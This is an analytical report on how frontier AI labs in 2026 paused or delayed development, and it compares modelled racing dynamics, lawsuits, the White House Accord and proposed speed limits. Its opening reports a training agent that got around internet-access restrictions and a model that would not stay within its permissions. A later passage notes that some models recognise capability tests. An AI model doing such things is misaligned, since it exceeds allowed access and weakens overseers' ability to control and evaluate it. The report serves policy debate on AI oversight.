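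OpenAI went further later that month, again because of problems with its own models. After an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September, the company paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

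Anthropic's clearest act of restraint was to delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* made the delay public on 30 November. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic might extend it. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and planned to add more than 100, including people who led capability work.

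Those staff moves are the opposite of what a racing company would do. The delay also went beyond what Anthropic's scaling policy still required, which suggests that a company can act more cautiously than it has committed to in writing. OpenAI's pauses are harder to attribute to a norm, because an accident gave the company its own reasons to stop.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training begins. Its author still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because the company told investors in October that it had put off training a new model "for more than a month", and a false statement in a listing document carries legal risks.

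### Why are release dates weak evidence?

Developers kept releasing models throughout these months. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The table lists the releases alongside the signs of restraint.

| Sign of restraint | Releases in the following or surrounding weeks |
|---|---|
| OpenAI announces its training pause, 18 August | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launch models on 1, 2 and 3 September |
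| Amodei publishes his first essay, 12 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
| News of OpenAI shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Google launches four Gemini 4 models by 18 November |
| Anthropic delays pre-training from November to January | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra follows by 17 November |

Model launches are poor evidence of whether developers have recently slowed down, because they reflect work done earlier. A company that launches a model in September has usually been working on it for months. Starting pre-training in January instead of November could affect releases only in 2027. The November launches therefore can't show whether Anthropic's delay was real or whether it slowed the company's research.

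Late releases can mislead in the opposite direction. Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that did this would look restrained while its best internal models improved as fast as before. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about seven weeks after the news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1, so cancelling a release doesn't necessarily set a company back far.

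Even the start of pre-training is an imperfect measure, because a company that delays a run can use the reserved chips for experiments instead. The best evidence of slower research would be a fall in the share of compute used for capability research, but no frontier developer publishes that share.

### How much can one lab achieve alone?

Gan estimates what happens in the three-lab model if one lab holds back and the other two respond in their own interest. The table compares this with a rule that sets the same research share for all three labs. The chance that the lab that holds back wins the prize follows from Gan's formulas.

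| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Restrained lab's chance of the prize | Catastrophe, one lab restrained | Catastrophe, common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (racing) | 50% | 33% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 19% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 14% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 1% | 57% | 6% |

A lab that nearly stops its capability research gives up almost all its chance of winning the prize, but reduces risk by only 27% as much as the same limit would if it applied to every lab. In Askell's terms, its exposure is very high. Its rivals slow down a little because each now has a nearly even chance of winning the prize, and so has more to lose in a catastrophe.

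Rivals might not slow down when one lab holds back. In Gan's main example, they don't respond to a very small act of restraint, and they would speed up if the prize were smaller compared with what labs keep anyway. A promise by all three labs to hold to the best common speed wouldn't last, because each would gain by breaking it.

A six-week delay would hurt a lab's chances much less. In the model, it would lower the lab's chance of the prize from 33% to 31% if it postponed the end of takeoff by the full six weeks. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in an industry where leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab can probably accept such a delay without a promise from its rivals, but it can't repeat it many times.

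The model leaves out the way Amodei expects restraint to spread. He calls it a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and rivals copy it to attract staff and customers. Amodei asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice.

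OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators is the best example from 2026. The practice was easy to copy, though, because admitting an evaluator doesn't in itself slow a company's research. Promising access was also easier than providing it. Mowshowitz thinks the labs are doing something useful but aren't giving evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

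No rival seems to have matched Anthropic's pre-training delay by early December. Amodei also concedes that his strategy works best for the leading company, but being ahead speeds up the field. A company that uses its position to spread good practices may therefore have to contribute to the race that makes those practices necessary.

### May competitors agree to slow down?

An agreement among the leading labs could achieve more than one lab can alone, but it might break the law. On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They claim that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). They argue that Amodei's essay and his rivals' replies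 formed an illegal deal to slow development, which would make their subscriptions less valuable.

According to ETV Bharat, the plaintiffs object to companies acting together to slow down without the government's permission. They accept that a company may slow down on its own for safety reasons, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. If the courts agree, companies will still be free to slow down individually, the method that achieves least in Gan's model, but a rule for everyone will have to come from the government.

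The companies had not responded to the allegations by 19 September, and no court seems to have ruled on them by early December. The plaintiffs' case is weakest on whether the alleged agreement existed. The companies' public statements of support fell well short of promising to produce less, and all the defendants have kept releasing models or developing new ones. For the reasons above, the releases are compatible with a secret agreement, but they don't help the plaintiffs prove it.

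It is also unclear whether subscribers would lose. In Dean and Larsen's example of pacing, customers' share of compute more than doubles, so subscribers would get more use of existing AI models but wait longer for better ones. Gan notes that this shift alone doesn't prove that consumers would benefit, because the model doesn't include prices or demand. Gan also distinguishes standards for safety and research speed from agreements on prices or output. Under US Department of Justice guidance, some joint research and standard-setting receives a "rule of reason" analysis, which weighs benefits against harm to competition.

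Amodei foresaw the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Altman welcomed federal safety rules but said companies didn't need to wait for a waiver to begin, according to Tom's Hardware. He may be right about sharing test methods or admitting evaluators, but a joint limit on research is much closer to what the plaintiffs describe.

### Does the White House Accord slow the race?

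Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It calls for four layers of control, in which each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an independent outside auditor, and appoints an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

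In Gan's model, the accord does not affect the race because it changes neither the prize nor each lab's share of the losses. Better safety work could lower the risk, but the labs would offset part of that benefit by going faster. The accord's text says that turning the steps into law may make sense, but this would only make the audits compulsory, and each lab could still choose its speed.

Gan's conclusion may be too strong in one respect, because the model treats safety as a share of compute, which a lab can provide without stopping anything else. In practice, a safeguard can also take time. OpenAI held back its largest training run in August while it strengthened its controls, and an auditor that refused to approve a run until the controls worked would have a similar effect. The accord would slow a company with weak controls if it gave auditors the power to stop a run, but it doesn't, and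 even then a company with good controls could go as fast as it liked.

### What would a speed limit look like?

In his second essay, Amodei asks Congress to limit the speed of AI development as well as require audits. Under his proposal, a frontier company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next ones, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Safety research is exempt from both. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested a much longer wait, under which companies could use only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

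A wait delays a company by less than its full length, because the previous model can continue the work. If a new model makes research twice as fast as the old one did, a 14-day wait sets the company back seven days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days sets it back 30 to 45. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a future with six more generations of Claude. Over that period, the delays would add up to six weeks under the 14-day rule and six to nine months under Amodei's proposed law, with its wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström thinks 14 days is far from adequate, and compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

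The wait also depends on distinguishing capability research from safety research, which is hard. A company that wanted to use its new model early could describe more of its work as safety research.

Dean and Larsen would instead cap capability research at 15% of a lab's compute from January 2027. In their invented example, a lab uses 66% of its compute for capability research, so the cap would divide its research compute by 4.4. If the lab's total compute quadrupled every year, as OpenAI's has been doing, its research compute would return to its old level after about 13 months, which is close to the year's delay that they expect. Gan's formula gives a shorter delay of about nine months, with takeoff lengthening from 16.5 months to 25.4, because takeoff ends before the lab has lost the full 13.

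The cap would lower the danger without making development safe. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 52% if all labs hold to a 10% research share and 66% if they hold to 25%, so a 15% cap would leave it between the two. Dean and Larsen also think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the time to set up a more lasting system of control.

A cap on the share of compute that a lab may use for research also becomes looser every year as the lab's total compute grows. If the total quadruples, so does the amount allowed for research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on total R&D compute instead. It argues that pausing training runs for six months or banning new data centres would have significant downsides.

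Amodei prefers limits on capability to limits on compute, according to Diario TI. Under his proposal, a qualified agency would block the training or release of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though he doesn't specify the thresholds. This would catch a dangerous model even if it needed little compute, and would let a company with better safeguards go faster. But it relies on tests that some models can recognise, whereas an auditor can check a compute limit by counting chip-hours, without testing the model.

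In the long run, the AI Futures Project prefers a direct limit on risk, for example an existential risk of less than 1% a month. Independent assessors would estimate the risk. Over an 18-month takeoff, a risk of 1% a month adds up to about 17%, compared with 75% in Gan's race. The AI Futures Project admits that such estimates are subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could misuse the rule.

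### Would a common rule protect the leaders?

Smaller developers worry that a slowdown would make the leaders' advantage permanent. David Bellamy, who works on open models at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, he said that whoever had the strongest model during an industry-wide freeze would dominate the market. Nick Frosst of the Canadian developer Cohere said that a privately coordinated slowdown would favour the few labs with the most compute, money and customers.

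Critics also doubt the leaders' motives. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and he doesn't think the industry should police itself. A leader can gain from a rule that it also sincerely believes in, so its motives don't determine whether the rule is good, but they are a reason to have someone else write it.

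The objection is strong against a freeze that applies to everyone, but Amodei wants his rules to cover only frontier companies. A cap on those companies alone would help followers catch up. If a follower has a quarter of a leader's compute, and the leader may use only 15% of its compute for capability research, the follower can match it by using 60% of its own. If the cap applied to both, the leader would still do four times as much research.

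Exempting followers, however, would shrink the gap between the leaders and everyone else, which makes racing more dangerous in Armstrong's model. A follower that reached the frontier would also suddenly come under the rule. A rule for everyone near the frontier would prevent this, but it would keep some followers behind. No choice of who the rule covers therefore fully protects both competition and safety.

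Foreign rivals pose a similar difficulty because an American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies. But pacing would also slow Chinese labs by giving them less to copy, and America's larger supply of compute leaves it some room to slow down. Amodei wants any agreement with China either to have "ironclad verifiability" or to be limited enough that cheating would not pose a mortal military threat. China's state-run *Global Times* called his plan an attempt to hold back the country's AI development, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

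President Trump is the more immediate obstacle to a binding rule. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", as Tom's Hardware reports, and wrote that only China was happy about a slowdown. He then signed the accord, which suggests that he will accept audits as long as they are voluntary and don't slow companies down. Some supporters of regulation in Congress want more than Amodei does. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar answered the second essay by promoting his bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to permanently ban superintelligent AI.
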